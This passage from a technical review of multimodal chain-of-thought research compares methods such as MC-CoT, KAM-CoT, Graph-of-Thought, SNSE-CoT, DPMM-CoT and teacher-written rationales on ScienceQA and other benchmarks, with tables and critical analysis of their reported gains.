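The rationales' ROUGE-L score rose only slightly, from 96.97 to 97.98, though this reduced the distance from a perfect score by a third. The share of wrong answers fell by 38%, from 15.09% to 9.36%. Tan and colleagues conclude that even slight improvements in rationales can make answers much better. That is plausible because much of the text is boilerplate. One point of ROUGE-L could be enough if many of the corrected words were decisive ones like "north" and "south", but the score alone can't show which words changed.

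### Good rationales, bad answers and the reverse

Tan and colleagues also sorted predictions by whether the rationale and the answer were good or bad. MC-CoT produced a good rationale with a good answer more often than Multimodal-CoT did, and a bad rationale with a bad answer less often. They define a good rationale only as one of high quality, so it is hard to know how strictly they judged.

The mixed cases are the most informative. If a bad answer follows a good rationale, the second stage failed. A good answer after a bad rationale means either that the error was harmless or that the model found the answer some other way. In one of the paper's examples, a question about a chart, MC-CoT writes degrees Fahrenheit instead of Celsius and still chooses correctly. The paper calls this resilience, but the unit may just have been irrelevant to the choice.

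Larger models also commonly reach correct answers through flawed rationales. In *Vision-Language Models Can Self-Improve Reasoning via Reflection*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2024) read 100 solutions with correct answers for each of several visual tasks. The share with a fully correct rationale ranged from 8% to 70% across tasks, and was higher in text-only reasoning. A typical flaw was misreading text in the image. *Do You See Me* (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet also sometimes answered correctly after describing the picture falsely. Agreement on an answer is therefore weak evidence that the rationales behind it are sound.

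### Other explanations for the gain

The ablations show that the gain comes from the rationale stage, but not that voting causes it. Averaging several dropout passes reduces the random noise in each training step, much as using less dropout would. It also brings training closer to the conditions at answering time, when dropout is off. Both effects are forms of regularization, meaning changes to training that help a model do better on new data, and neither requires the passes to correct each other's reasoning.

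Extra computation may also explain the gain. If the version without rationale voting made only one pass per example, it used less computation per step. A good control would make the same number of passes, but compute a separate loss for each and average the losses. If this model also reached about 90%, the gain would come from the extra passes, and combining the predictions would be unnecessary.

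The answering model's training data could also matter. According to the paper's formulas, this model is trained on the combined rationale instead of the gold one. If so, its training data included the kind of errors that appear at test time, unlike that of Multimodal-CoT's answering model.

Nobody appears to have published an independent reproduction of these results. The code repository, *Multimodal Consistent Chain-of-Thought (MC-CoT)*, provides a training script and a trained base model for ScienceQA, so anyone can check that model's score. Finding the cause of the gain would require training new models with the missing controls.

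### Voting and search in newer models

Later work on VLMs mostly uses several samples when the model answers, and simple voting has helped less there than it helped PaLM with arithmetic. *Efficient Test-Time Scaling for Small Vision-Language Models* (2025) compared its own method with four existing ones, including self-consistency, and found that most of those four did not consistently beat the unmodified model. *VisConf* (2026) cites recent research that found modest gains from sampling a single VLM several times, and notes that a vote count gives no information about the quality of the reasoning.

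The main alternative to voting is to score the candidates. In *best-of-N*, a separate reward model rates N complete responses and the highest-rated one is chosen, even if no other response gives the same answer. *Limits and Gains of Test-Time Scaling in Vision-Language Reasoning* (2025) recommends voting where such ratings are expensive or unreliable.

Rating can also start before the response is complete. Xu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *LLaVA-CoT*, fine-tuned Llama 3.2 11B Vision on about 99,000 examples with rationales written by GPT-4o. Each rationale has a summary of the task, a caption of the relevant parts of the image, the reasoning and a conclusion, with markers around each stage. This structure allows a search after every stage:

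1. The model writes M candidates for the current stage.
2. A reward model rates them, and the best N go on to the next stage. Each produces M/N continuations.
3. If no candidate reaches a set threshold, the model goes back and rewrites the previous stage, up to a fixed number of times.

The third step is needed because better reasoning can't repair a bad caption. If the caption gives the wrong poles, each continuation starts from the same false fact. Fine-tuning alone raised the average score on six benchmarks by 5.8 points. Xu and colleagues report that with the search, the score rose by 9.4 points in total over the original model, so most of the gain seems to come from the training.

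In *Unveiling Chain of Step Reasoning for Vision-Language Models with Fine-grained Rewards* (2025), the model samples several versions of each reasoning step, keeps the one that a reward model rates highest, and continues from there. The paper reports that this works better than rating complete responses when both use the same amount of sampling.

A model can also learn to choose among its own answers. Cheng and colleagues trained VLMs to read three candidate solutions together with the image and give the correct answer. This beat majority voting on all six tasks. For Qwen2-VL on geometry problems, it raised the score from 51.72 for a single solution to 57.96. Unlike majority voting, this method lets the model look at the image again and choose an answer that only one candidate gave.

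### When the samples share a misreading

A vote removes errors that vary from sample to sample. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model misreads the picture in the same way every time on 20% of two-option questions and gives the right answer 75% of the time on the rest. A single sample is then right 60% of the time, and a vote over five samples is right 72% of the time. Adding more samples can never raise the vote's accuracy above 80%.

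Voting can reduce accuracy when the wrong answer is the more likely one. *It's the Decoding Format, Not the Perturbation* (Zheng and Kurban, 2026) gives an example in which the question's wording suggests the answer "seed" but the picture shows a leaf. Of eight responses from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, five were "seed" and three were "leaf", so the majority answer was wrong. If each sample had a 3-in-8 chance of being "leaf", a single sample would be right 37.5% of the time and a majority of nine only about 22%.

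Each of the eight samples used the image, but the vote only counts their answers and does not use the image again. Zheng and Kurban therefore tested a method that crops the image, masks its background or changes its brightness, asks for short answers about each altered version, and gives more weight to answers that remain stable. As a control, they asked for the same number of short answers about the original image.

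| Benchmark | Vote on reasoned answers | With short answers on altered images | With short answers on the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextVQA (reading text in photographs) | 54.4% | 86.2% | 87.6% |
| MATH-Vision | 25.6% | 26.0% | 25.3% |
| MMMU | 49.5% | 50.3% | 50.1% |
| ViLP (wording suggests a wrong answer) | 53.2% | 52.3% | 53.7% |

The control shows that the method's apparent gain of almost 32 points on TextVQA comes from adding short answers, not from altering the image. The method did not help on ViLP, which contains the kind of question it was designed for. Zheng and Kurban scored answers by exact match, so part of the TextVQA gain may come from short answers being easier to match.

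Voting can cancel random errors, but it can't correct a detail that the model misreads every time. Perception errors are a large share of the mistakes that VLMs make in long reasoning. *HopChain* (2026) found them to be the largest group, and noted that later steps can look coherent even when they build on a false reading. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) found that they made up the majority of errors in Vision-R1, a VLM trained to reason. Some of these errors may still be random. The same paper found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B's performance at judging statements about the image fell almost to the level of guessing toward the end of its reasoning.

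The shared error may also arise after the model has processed the picture correctly. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) studied cases where the image contradicts the language model's prior. Simple classifiers recovered the visual detail from the model's early layers almost equally well whether the model then answered from the image or from its prior. Drawing more samples would not fix this either, because each one goes through the same faulty choice between the two.

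Different models' errors are not always independent. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) shows six cases in which three separately trained VLMs confidently gave the same wrong answer and largely ignored the image. The paper selected these cases because they showed this behavior, so they don't indicate how often it occurs.

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classified 8,573 failures by 24 models on 522 visual tasks into eleven causes. On the 503 tasks that at least five models failed, a median of 80% of the failing models did so for the same cause. Models that fail for the same cause can still give different answers, so that 80% would not necessarily have voted together. But the result suggests that adding models to a vote adds fewer independent answers than the number of models added.

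## Adding outside knowledge, graph structure and wrong examples

Voting combines predictions a model already makes, so it can't supply a fact the model lacks or a detail missing from its image features. Between May 2023 and May 2024, four research groups kept the two separately trained stages of Multimodal-CoT and tried to improve the rationale in other ways. KAM-CoT and Graph-of-Thought add a graph to the input, SNSE-CoT trains on deliberately wrong rationales, and DPMM-CoT replaces the image features. After examining Multimodal-CoT's errors, Zhang and colleagues had suggested adding commonsense knowledge and more informative image features.

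### KAM-CoT: facts from a knowledge graph

A knowledge graph stores facts as links between concepts, such as "a magnet has a pole". Mondal, Modi and colleagues (2024), in *KAM-CoT*, use ConceptNet, a large public graph of general knowledge. For each question, their system extracts a small part of it:

1. Match words in the question, context and options to concepts in ConceptNet.
2. For every pair of matched concepts, add any concept linked directly to both. Repeat this once with the enlarged set, so that up to two intermediate concepts can connect a pair.
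3. Keep the 200 highest-ranked concepts.

Each concept starts with a vector from the same language encoder that reads the question. Two graph layers then mix in information from neighboring concepts. The first layer distinguishes 34 kinds of link (17 relations, each in two directions). Mondal and colleagues avoid adding more layers because repeated mixing can make the concepts' vectors too similar.

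Let T be the text vectors and C the image information matched to each text token. A second attention step of the same form matches concepts to text tokens and gives K. A gate then mixes all three sources:

F = α · T + β · C + γ · K, with α + β + γ = 1

Each entry of each vector has its own weight, so the model can ignore an unhelpful graph and still use the image. Both stages receive the graph.

ConceptNet may link magnets to attraction, but it contains nothing about which poles face each other in a particular picture. The best version of KAM-CoT therefore also looks up concepts from a machine-written caption. These are the results with the language model FLAN-T5 at its base size:

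| Input besides the question text | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Image features | 85.85% |
| Image features and caption | 87.74% |
| Image features, caption and graph | 92.62% |
| The same, with caption words also used to find concepts | 93.87% |

The graph adds 4.88 points, or about 207 test questions, which is too large a gain to be explained by the chance selection of test questions. It is less clear that the facts in the graph caused the gain. In shorter training runs with T5, accuracy rose only from 88.66% to 89.51% when the graph grew from 50 concepts to 200. Using caption words to find concepts added 1.25 points with FLAN-T5 but only 0.03 with T5.

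The gain is also very uneven across subjects. The full system scored 92.24% in social science, up from 74.92% for the version with a caption but no graph, and gained about 3 points in each of the other two subjects. Although social science makes up only about a fifth of the test set, it accounts for roughly 60% of the total improvement. The 2023 version of Multimodal-CoT was unusually weak in this subject. The same language model with the same image features scored 87.40% there when it answered directly, about 10 points more than that version. The 2024 version of Multimodal-CoT matched KAM-CoT without using a knowledge graph. Much of KAM-CoT's gain may therefore come from fixing a weakness of the older system.

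The graph may also help the model recognize the type of question. The graph depends only on the text and the caption, so questions with the same wording get similar graphs, and ScienceQA has many such questions. Training the system with each question's graph replaced by one from an unrelated question could test this, but the ablations in the main paper do not include this control.

### Graph-of-Thought: structure from the text itself

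Yao, Li and Zhao (2023), in *Beyond Chain-of-Thought, Effective Graph-of-Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, build a graph without outside facts. A standard extraction program breaks the input text into triples of subject, verb and object. Each part becomes a node, with links from subject to verb and from verb to object. A second program merges expressions that refer to the same thing, such as "the magnet" and "it", into one node. In the first stage, the text is the question, context, options and an image caption. In the second, it also includes the generated rationale, so a false statement about the poles would enter the graph too.

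The purpose is to bring related statements closer together. If one sentence connects an earthquake to shaking earth and another connects shaking earth to moving ground, the graph contains a path from the earthquake to the moving ground. A graph attention network then updates each node with a weighted average of its neighbors. Attention and a gate combine the result with the text and image:

F = (1 − λ) · T + λ · C + λ · K

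Here K comes from the text's own graph. The image and graph share the weight λ, so the gate can't suppress a bad graph without also suppressing the image.

Yao and colleagues ran two controls that KAM-CoT lacks, using UnifiedQA as the language model and DETR for the image features:

| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Multimodal-CoT | 77.67% |
| Multimodal-CoT, enlarged to the same size as Graph-of-Thought | 79.17% |
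| Graph-of-Thought | 81.21% |
| Graph-of-Thought with a random graph | 76.74% |

These results are better evidence that the content of the graph matters. Extra parameters explain 1.50 of the 3.54 points gained, and replacing the graph with a random one removes the whole gain. However, the shared gate may make the random graph look worse than no graph. The baseline is also surprisingly weak, since Zhang and colleagues reported 84.91% with the same language model and image encoder in 2023.

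On AQUA-RAT, a text-only set of algebra questions, the graph raised the base model's accuracy from 30.09% to 32.09%, while a random graph gave 30.31%. Adding the extracted triples to the input as ordinary text gave 31.20%, which is more than half of the graph's gain. Yao and colleagues report variation of more than a point on either side of both the 30.09% and 32.09% scores, so the result is weak evidence.

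The paper's main ScienceQA comparison contains an error. The row labeled as the base Multimodal-CoT model, with 85.19%, matches the published results of the 6-billion-parameter LLaMA-Adapter in every column. The correct figure for the 2024 Multimodal-CoT is 85.31%, which lowers the overall gain only from 2.40 to 2.28 points. But the gain in social science falls from 5.25 points to 1.20. The paper's claim that its model's advantage grows with grade level also relies on the wrong row.

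The similarly named *Graph of Thoughts* (2023) is a prompting method in which a language model generates several intermediate ideas, and the system can combine them or return to an earlier one. The survey *Igniting Language Intelligence* (2023) distinguishes this method, which uses a graph to organize generation, from that of Yao and colleagues, which takes a graph as input.

### SNSE-CoT: learning from rationales that are almost right

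The usual training loss rewards a text that matches the gold rationale in all but one word, even if that word reverses the meaning. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Semantics in Multimodal Chain of Thought via Soft Negative Sampling*, use such texts as training material. They call them *soft negatives* because the wording is close to the gold rationale but the meaning is wrong. Their paper uses the magnet question as an example:

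| Text | Key sentence (reworded) |
|---|---|
| Gold rationale | One magnet's north pole lies nearest the other's south pole. |
| Soft negative | One magnet's south pole lies nearest the other's south pole. |

A program makes the negatives by adding or removing a negation, or by changing a number, a direction, a unit or the stated answer option. It makes one small change at a time and generates new negatives in each pass through the training data.

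The system represents the generated rationale, the gold rationale and a negative by vectors h, h⁺ and h⁻. It then compares their cosine similarities, which measure how closely the vectors point in the same direction:

Δ = cos(h, h⁻) − cos(h, h⁺)

For k negatives, the additional loss is

L_BML = (1/k) · Σ [max(0, Δ + 0.1) + max(0, −Δ − 0.3)]

This loss is zero when the generated rationale is closer to the gold rationale than to the wrong one by a margin of 0.1 to 0.3. The first term applies when the margin is below 0.1. The second applies when it is above 0.3, because a text that differs by one word should still have a fairly similar vector.

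| Similarity to gold | Similarity to negative | Δ | Additional loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.90 | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.95 | 0.75 | −0.20 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.55 | −0.40 | 0.10 |

The rationale model minimizes the ordinary loss plus 0.1 times this one. The answering model trains as before.

The formula for h uses the encoder's embedding layer, which represents each word separately, and then takes a maximum. If this is the maximum over all words, h depends on which words occur but not on their order or number. The training rationale includes the lecture, which already mentions both north and south poles. Changing one "north" to "south" would then leave h unchanged, and the loss could not distinguish the negative from the gold text. Either the code differs from the printed formula or some of the method's gain has another cause.

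SNSE-CoT scored 87.46% at the base size and 94.48% at the large size, gains of 2.55 and 2.80 points over the 2023 Multimodal-CoT. The base model scored 85.57% when the negatives stayed the same during training, so varying them seems to help. Removing the changes to answer options lowered accuracy to 85.69%, while removing the number changes lowered it only to 87.12%.

Counting remained difficult. In one example with six particles on the left of a membrane and two on the right, the model wrote five and two. Training with a negative example that has the wrong count penalizes that particular mistake, but it gives the model no new information about the picture.

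### DPMM-CoT: image features trained for reasoning

Multimodal-CoT's image encoder computes its features without using the question. DETR was trained to detect objects and CLIP to match images with captions. Either could represent "two bar magnets" well but keep little detail about the letters on their ends. The later attention step selects from these features, so it can't recover a letter they don't represent.

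He, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-modal Latent Space Learning for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, replace DETR with the image encoder of Stable Diffusion, an image generator. It compresses a picture into an array of numbers, Z₀, from which a decoder can rebuild the picture. During training, the system adds random noise ε:

Zₜ = √ᾱₜ · Z₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

The value ᾱₜ controls how much of the original remains at noise level t. A second network, the UNet, reads the noisy image features together with the text vectors T and predicts the noise. The full loss adds the error of this prediction to the ordinary loss for the rationale or answer:

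L = L_text + E‖ε − ε̂(Zₜ, t, T)‖²

The UNet's weights stay fixed, while both losses update the image encoder and text encoder. This should teach them to produce compatible features. When the trained system answers a question, it encodes the image and combines the result directly with the text, without using the noise or the UNet. The image encoder has learned from questions in training, but it still processes a new image without using the question about it.

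The base model scored 90.97%, compared with 84.91% for Multimodal-CoT. He and colleagues' ablations suggest that the proposed training explains only a minority of this gain:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Multimodal-CoT with DETR | 84.91% |
| Multimodal-CoT with CLIP | 86.32% |
| DPMM-CoT, image encoder and UNet starting from random weights | 86.09% |
| DPMM-CoT, image encoder kept fixed | 88.99% |
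| DPMM-CoT, no UNet | 89.44% |
| Full DPMM-CoT | 90.97% |

The version with a fixed image encoder already achieves two-thirds of the gain, even though fixed features were the presumed problem. Accuracy also rose by 4.46 points on questions with neither an image nor text context, where better image features cannot help directly. Other changes in training may have contributed.

### Comparing the gains

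The next table compares each method with the Multimodal-CoT baseline reported in its paper. For Graph-of-Thought at the base size, the table instead uses the correct baseline of 85.31%. The parameter counts are for the language model in one stage.

| Method | Language model | Baseline | Method's score | Gain | Gain in social science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAM-CoT | T5, 223 million | 84.91% | 92.48% | 7.57 | 15.04 |
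| KAM-CoT | FLAN-T5, 250 million | 87.74% | 93.87% | 6.13 | 17.32 |
| Graph-of-Thought | FLAN-Alpaca, 223 million | 85.31% | 87.59% | 2.28 | 1.20 |
| Graph-of-Thought | FLAN-Alpaca, 738 million | 90.45% | 90.81% | 0.36 | −0.13 |
| SNSE-CoT | UnifiedQA, 223 million | 84.91% | 87.46% | 2.55 | 1.68 |
| SNSE-CoT | UnifiedQA, 738 million | 91.68% | 94.48% | 2.80 | 8.33 |
| DPMM-CoT | UnifiedQA, 223 million | 84.91% | 90.97% | 6.06 | 10.68 |
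| DPMM-CoT | UnifiedQA, 738 million | 91.68% | 93.35% | 1.67 | 8.33 |

KAM-CoT's graph encoder adds about 30 million parameters, and Graph-of-Thought's adds about 10 million. DPMM-CoT's image encoder has 83 million parameters, compared with 60 million for DETR. Size is therefore unlikely to explain the larger gains.

Social science accounts for the entire improvement of the large DPMM-CoT model, whose average over the other two subjects fell slightly. Its social science score of 90.33% is still below that of the large 2024 Multimodal-CoT.

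A difference of one or two points on ScienceQA is weak evidence that one method is better than another. If the 4,241 test questions were independent, a score near 90% would have a standard error of about 0.46 points. But the questions cover only 379 skills, about 11 questions per skill. If success on questions of the same skill had a correlation of 0.3, a figure chosen for illustration, the standard error would roughly double. A small gain may then come from the model learning to handle a few kinds of question.

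Ordinary design choices have effects of the same size. Replacing UnifiedQA with FLAN-T5 raised the large 2023 Multimodal-CoT's score from 91.68% to 93.02%, nearly matching the large DPMM-CoT. In experiments by He et al., using blank images instead of zeros for questions without a picture lowered the score by 1.20 points.

The gains of around six points on this test are real, but they don't show that the models reason better on new material. KAM-CoT also beat its baseline by 3.67 points on A-OKVQA, which is better evidence because that dataset is less repetitive.

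### What remains in 2025 and 2026

The idea of adding outside knowledge has lasted better than KAM-CoT's particular architecture. Wang and colleagues place KAM-CoT in a broader group of methods that retrieve world knowledge. Many of these methods now put the knowledge in the prompt or let the model search for it. One example is Tan and colleagues' retrieval method, which needs no graph encoder or further training.

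Graphs also remain in use. *ReGraP-LLaVA* (2025), which presents a graph-based personal assistant, cites KAM-CoT and two simpler approaches, CCoT and GraphVis. CCoT prompts a VLM to list the objects in an image and their relations before answering. GraphVis turns a knowledge graph into a picture for the VLM to read. *Large Language Models Meet Text-Attributed Graphs* (2025) describes Think on Graph, in which a language model moves through a knowledge graph step by step to find facts for its reasoning.

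Researchers also still train models on wrong rationales, but newer methods often use ones the model itself wrote. Current VLMs still address the concern behind DPMM-CoT, but in a different way. Qwen3-VL, for example, trains its vision encoder together with the language model and does not use DPMM-CoT's noise-prediction step.

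## Rationales written by a stronger model

Multimodal-CoT and its successors learned mainly from human-written rationales, which few datasets contain. *Improve Vision Language Model Chain-of-thought Reasoning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, a different group from Multimodal-CoT's) gives the example of a question about how many foods a bar chart shows. An annotator can answer by just writing "14", but to write a rationale they have to go through all the bars. Most datasets of questions about images therefore have short answers and little reasoning.

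Human rationales, such as those in A-OKVQA, can also be too short for a model to learn much from. A large model can write hundreds of words for every question at low cost, so from 2023 on developers increasingly used one as a teacher. But the student also trains on the teacher's mistakes.

### The usual pipeline

Most projects follow some version of these steps:

1. Select images and questions, usually from existing datasets with known answers, and remove pictures that also occur in the tests. Bansal, Sachan and colleagues (2026), in *HoneyBee*, a study of how to build such training data, found 856 items with test images among the 338,700 in one of their sources.
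2. Ask the teacher for a rationale. It may receive the picture, a caption or only the text of the question, and the developer may or may not show it the correct answer.
3. Compare the teacher's final answer with the known one and discard rationales that end in a different answer.
4. Rewrite the remaining text where necessary, for example to fix its format or to remove mentions of a caption that the student will not see.
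5. Fine-tune the student to produce the rationale and answer from the image and question.

Rewriting questions and rationales can make the students less accurate. When Bansal and colleagues had a language model rewrite half of theirs so that each question had ten options, the students' average accuracy fell from 40.1% to 34.6%. The experiment does not separate errors in the rewriting from the effect of the extra options.

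### Early results on ScienceQA

Zhang and colleagues tried machine-written rationales in the 2024 version of Multimodal-CoT. InstructBLIP wrote the rationales for questions with a picture, and ChatGPT wrote the rest. Zhang and colleagues report that training on these rationales gave accuracy comparable to training on human ones. Neither teacher was good at answering the questions itself, with InstructBLIP scoring 60.50% on questions with a picture and ChatGPT 65.95% overall. The student did much better than both, probably because it also trained on the dataset's correct answers.

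Wang, Hu and colleagues compared two kinds of machine-written rationale in *T-SciQ* (2024). They kept the settings of the 2023 Multimodal-CoT and replaced its training rationales with text from GPT-3.5. To get a plain rationale, they gave GPT-3.5 the question, context, options and correct answer, and asked for a detailed explanation.

A plan-based rationale took three prompts. GPT-3.5 first used several questions and answers to write a one-sentence lecture for a whole skill, such as reading compass directions on a map. It then wrote a general plan for questions of that type. Finally, it followed the plan for each question. For the magnets, a plan might be to find the nearest poles, compare them and apply the rule for like and unlike poles.

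For each skill, Wang and colleagues then had an answering model try the validation questions with each kind of rationale. They used the kind that led to fewer errors as the training text.

| Training rationales | Base model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 84.91% | 91.68% |
| Plain | 85.99% | 93.44% |
| Plan-based | 88.56% | 94.11% |
| Mixed by skill | 91.75% | 96.18% |

The mixture beat the better of the two kinds alone by 3.19 points with the base model and 2.07 with the large model. Changing the teacher mattered less. Wang and colleagues tried nine combinations of three OpenAI models, and even the worst beat the human rationales.

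These gains have familiar weaknesses. About 60% of the large model's gain comes from social science, where the 2023 baseline was unusually weak. The selection step still uses human work, because the answering model that chooses between rationales trains on some of ScienceQA's original ones. And if GPT-3.5 was given the correct answers when it wrote the validation rationales, as it was for the training rationales, the selection step may favor whichever kind of rationale states the answer more plainly.

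The paper's results on text-only datasets need more caution. On AQUA-RAT's algebra questions, T-SciQ scored 74.80%, while an earlier method of training on machine-written rationales scored 24.02% and Yao and colleagues' small T5 model reached only about 32%. Rationales written with knowledge of the test answers would produce a gain this large, and the main paper does not describe the set-up in enough detail to rule this out.

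### A teacher that cannot see the picture

GPT-3.5 wrote its rationales without seeing ScienceQA's images. In one of the paper's examples, the question is which of four states on a map is farthest north. The human rationale is to find the north arrow on the compass rose. GPT-3.5's rationale is that West Virginia lies in the Appalachian region and the other three states are in the south and southwest. Wang and colleagues present this as an advantage because the rationale contains knowledge that the human one lacks. But it teaches geography instead of map reading, so it would not help with a map of an invented country.

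The effect appears when the student also loses its image features. The first row of the table comes from the 2023 Multimodal-CoT paper, and all the figures are for base-size models.

| Training rationales | Without image features | With image features | Gain from the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 70.53% | 84.91% | 14.38 |
| Plain | 84.44% | 85.99% | 1.55 |
| Plan-based | 85.38% | 88.56% | 3.18 |
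| Mixed by skill | 87.24% | 91.75% | 4.51 |

Training on GPT-3.5's rationales raised the student's accuracy on ScienceQA but seems to have made it depend less on the image. The student could answer nearly as well from the text alone, whereas with human rationales it needed the image to avoid making up what the rationale had to describe.

A teacher model that isn't given the picture can still infer part of what it shows from the correct answer. If the answer is that two magnets attract, the teacher can infer that a north pole faces a south pole. If the answer is that they repel, the facing poles could both be north or both be south, so the teacher has to guess or stay vague. A wrong guess gives the student a false description to imitate, even though the rationale reaches the right conclusion.

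A caption reduces this problem but does not remove it. Bansal and colleagues found that, without the picture, their teacher answered 42% of the questions correctly from the text alone and 55% when it also had a caption it had written itself. The other 45% presumably depended largely on details that the caption omitted or got wrong. Developers still use captions when the best available reasoning model accepts only text, as in the VLAA-Thinking dataset, for which DeepSeek-R1 reasoned from captions.

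### Short answers do little to teach reasoning

In 2025, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tested whether training on short answers also improves a model's written reasoning, in which case developers would hardly need rationales. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter LLaVA-NeXT model on 450 examples of short answers and 450 examples of reasoning, so that it could follow either format. For further versions, they added about 26,000 examples from ChartQA with short answers, rationales or both. They tested each version with a prompt for a direct answer and a prompt for reasoning first.

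| Added ChartQA training data | Direct answer | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | 71.2% |
| Short answers | 73.1% | 71.8% |
| Rationales | 70.8% | 81.4% |
| Both | 74.9% | 81.7% |

Training on short answers raised direct accuracy by 2.9 points and accuracy with reasoning by 0.6, while training on rationales raised accuracy with reasoning by 10.2. The short answers may have added so little partly because the original model had already trained on ChartQA, whose annotations are short answers. The rationales were new to it, and each gave it far more text to learn from.

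Training on all nine of the study's datasets gave a less extreme result. Averaged over eight tests, short answers raised direct accuracy by 5.6 points and accuracy with reasoning by 2.9. On ScienceQA the gains were 16.1 and 11.0 points, so the model learned something from short answers that it could use while reasoning. Short answers were least useful for questions that require calculation. On the mathematics benchmark MathVista, they lowered accuracy with reasoning by 1.7 points.

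Training on rationales alone also improved direct answers, by 4.2 points on average. Training on both kinds of data gave the best results in both formats, averaging 72.8% for direct answers and 74.4% for reasoning first. This combined model still did better with direct answers on DocVQA, TextVQA and AI2D. Zhang and colleagues suggest that many of these questions only require the model to find a fact, so a long rationale doesn't help and may lower accuracy.

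GPT-4o wrote the 193,000 rationales, most of them around 100 words long. Zhang and colleagues gave it the image, the question and the short answer, and prompted it to explain the visual clues without stating the answer at the beginning or mentioning that its result agreed with the reference. GPT-4o then gave its own answer, and they discarded the example if this differed from the annotation.

### Short answers as rewards

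In a second stage, the fine-tuned student wrote 32 responses to each question, and Zhang and colleagues used the short answers again to mark each response right or wrong. They kept questions that the student answered correctly between 25% and 85% of the time, and formed up to three pairs of one right and one wrong response per question. This gave 64,800 pairs from ChartQA, A-OKVQA and mathematics datasets.

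They trained on the pairs with *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), which makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. Let y⁺ be a response with the right answer, y⁻ one with a wrong answer, π the model in training and π₀ a fixed copy of the model from before this stage. The loss for one pair is:

L = −log σ(0.1 · [log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))])

Here σ is the sigmoid function, and all probabilities are conditioned on the image and question. The loss falls when training raises the probability of y⁺ by a larger factor than that of y⁻, with both factors measured against the original model. In the magnet example, y⁺ could be a rationale that ends in "attract" and y⁻ one that ends in "repel". Rationales are sorted into y⁺ and y⁻ by comparing their final answers with the short answer, so nobody has to check the reasoning.

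This stage raised average accuracy with reasoning from 74.4% to 75.3%, a small gain compared with the 11.7 points from the supervised stage. It improved seven of the eight tests, although the pairs came from only a few of the datasets. The result also depended on cutting the responses to 90 tokens. When Zhang and colleagues trained on full responses, ChartQA accuracy fell from 83.0% to 80.6%, but with the shortened ones it rose to 84.2%.

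The DPO model also seems to have learned something about where a rationale goes wrong. In two published examples, it scored the words that introduced an error, such as a misread chart label, much lower than the earlier model did. Two examples are too few to show how reliably it does this.

### The four parts of LLaVA-CoT

GPT-4o also wrote the roughly 100,000 training rationales for Xu and colleagues' LLaVA-CoT. For the magnets, their four parts could look like this:

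| Part | Illustrative text |
|---|---|
| Summary | I need to decide whether the magnets attract, so I will compare the nearest poles. |
| Caption | The north pole of the left magnet is next to the south pole of the right one. |
| Reasoning | Unlike poles attract, and these poles are unlike. |
| Conclusion | (A) |

The caption makes the student describe the picture before it reasons, so a person can more easily see whether an error began in the description or in the logic. The format doesn't guarantee that the caption is right or that the reasoning uses it.

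Xu and colleagues' 5.8-point gain from fine-tuning came from a combination of new questions, a strong teacher and the four-part format. Measuring what each contributes requires an experiment that changes one and holds the others fixed.

### HoneyBee: where the questions come from

Bansal and colleagues ran such experiments with one teacher, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, and two students from the Perception Language Model (PLM) family, with 3 and 8 billion parameters. The teacher wrote new rationales for the images and questions of six existing datasets, so differences in the results do not come from the original rationales. Scores are averages over both students and five benchmarks, most of them about mathematics.

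| Source of images and questions | Questions used | Accuracy, all rationales | Share with the right answer | Accuracy, only those rationales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViRL | 38,900 | 39.1% | 61% | 40.1% |
| Math-LLaVA | 50,000 | 37.7% | 58% | 37.6% |
| R1-OneVision | 50,000 | 37.3% | 45% | 36.2% |
| ThinkLite-VL-Hard | 11,000 | 36.4% | 36% | 37.1% |
| LLaVA-CoT | 50,000 | 36.3% | 55% | 35.7% |
| MMK12 | 17,600 | 36.0% | 51% | 35.8% |

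The best and worst sources are 4.1 points apart when comparing the better version of each. The number of examples does not explain the ranking, since ThinkLite-VL-Hard reached 37.1% with about 4,000 filtered examples, a higher score than LLaVA-CoT's questions achieved with 50,000. LLaVA-CoT may rank low partly because of the choice of tests, as its questions cover subjects beyond mathematics.

Mixing sources gave lower scores than using ViRL alone. Models trained on samples of up to 50,000 examples from the best two, the best four or all six sources scored between 38.2% and 38.6%.

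The paper labels many relative percentage gains as "percentage points", so it reports the 4.1-point gap as 11.4. One student's average has a standard error of about 0.7 points if the test questions are independent, and the researchers used the same tests to pick the best of five training checkpoints. A one-point gain is therefore weak evidence, but a four-point gap is much harder to explain by chance.

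### Captions and text-only problems

Starting from the filtered ViRL data, Bansal and colleagues tried adding a caption before each solution. In every version, the student learned to write the caption and then the solution. The versions differed only in how the teacher produced the captions and solutions.

| How the teacher wrote the text | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Solution only | 40.1% |
| Caption and solution separately | 41.4% |
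| Caption and solution in one response | 40.0% |
| Caption first, then a solution with the caption in the prompt | 37.8% |

Writing the caption and solution separately worked best, with a gain of about one point. Writing both in one response, the closest option to LLaVA-CoT's method, brought no gain. Giving the teacher its own caption made the data worse than having no caption, even though the teacher still had the image. Perhaps it relied on the caption and used the image less, while a separate solution required it to read the relevant facts from the image again.

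Captions also save computation when the student votes over several answers. It can write one caption and reuse it for 64 solutions, which reduced the total on MathVista from 42,600 tokens to 24,500 at similar accuracy. The paper reports a 73% reduction, but the token counts show a 42% reduction. However, any misreading in the shared caption affects all 64 votes.

Adding text-only reasoning problems helped more than adding captions, raising the average to 43.1% and scores on MATH500, a text-only mathematics test, from 39.2% to 59.7%. Zhang and colleagues found much less benefit. Two text-only mathematics datasets changed MathVista accuracy by between 0 and 1.4 points, while adding ChartQA's rationales raised it by 5.5. The two studies used different text data and student models. Bansal and colleagues' students could not write multimodal reasoning before this training, so they may have had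 more to learn from text.

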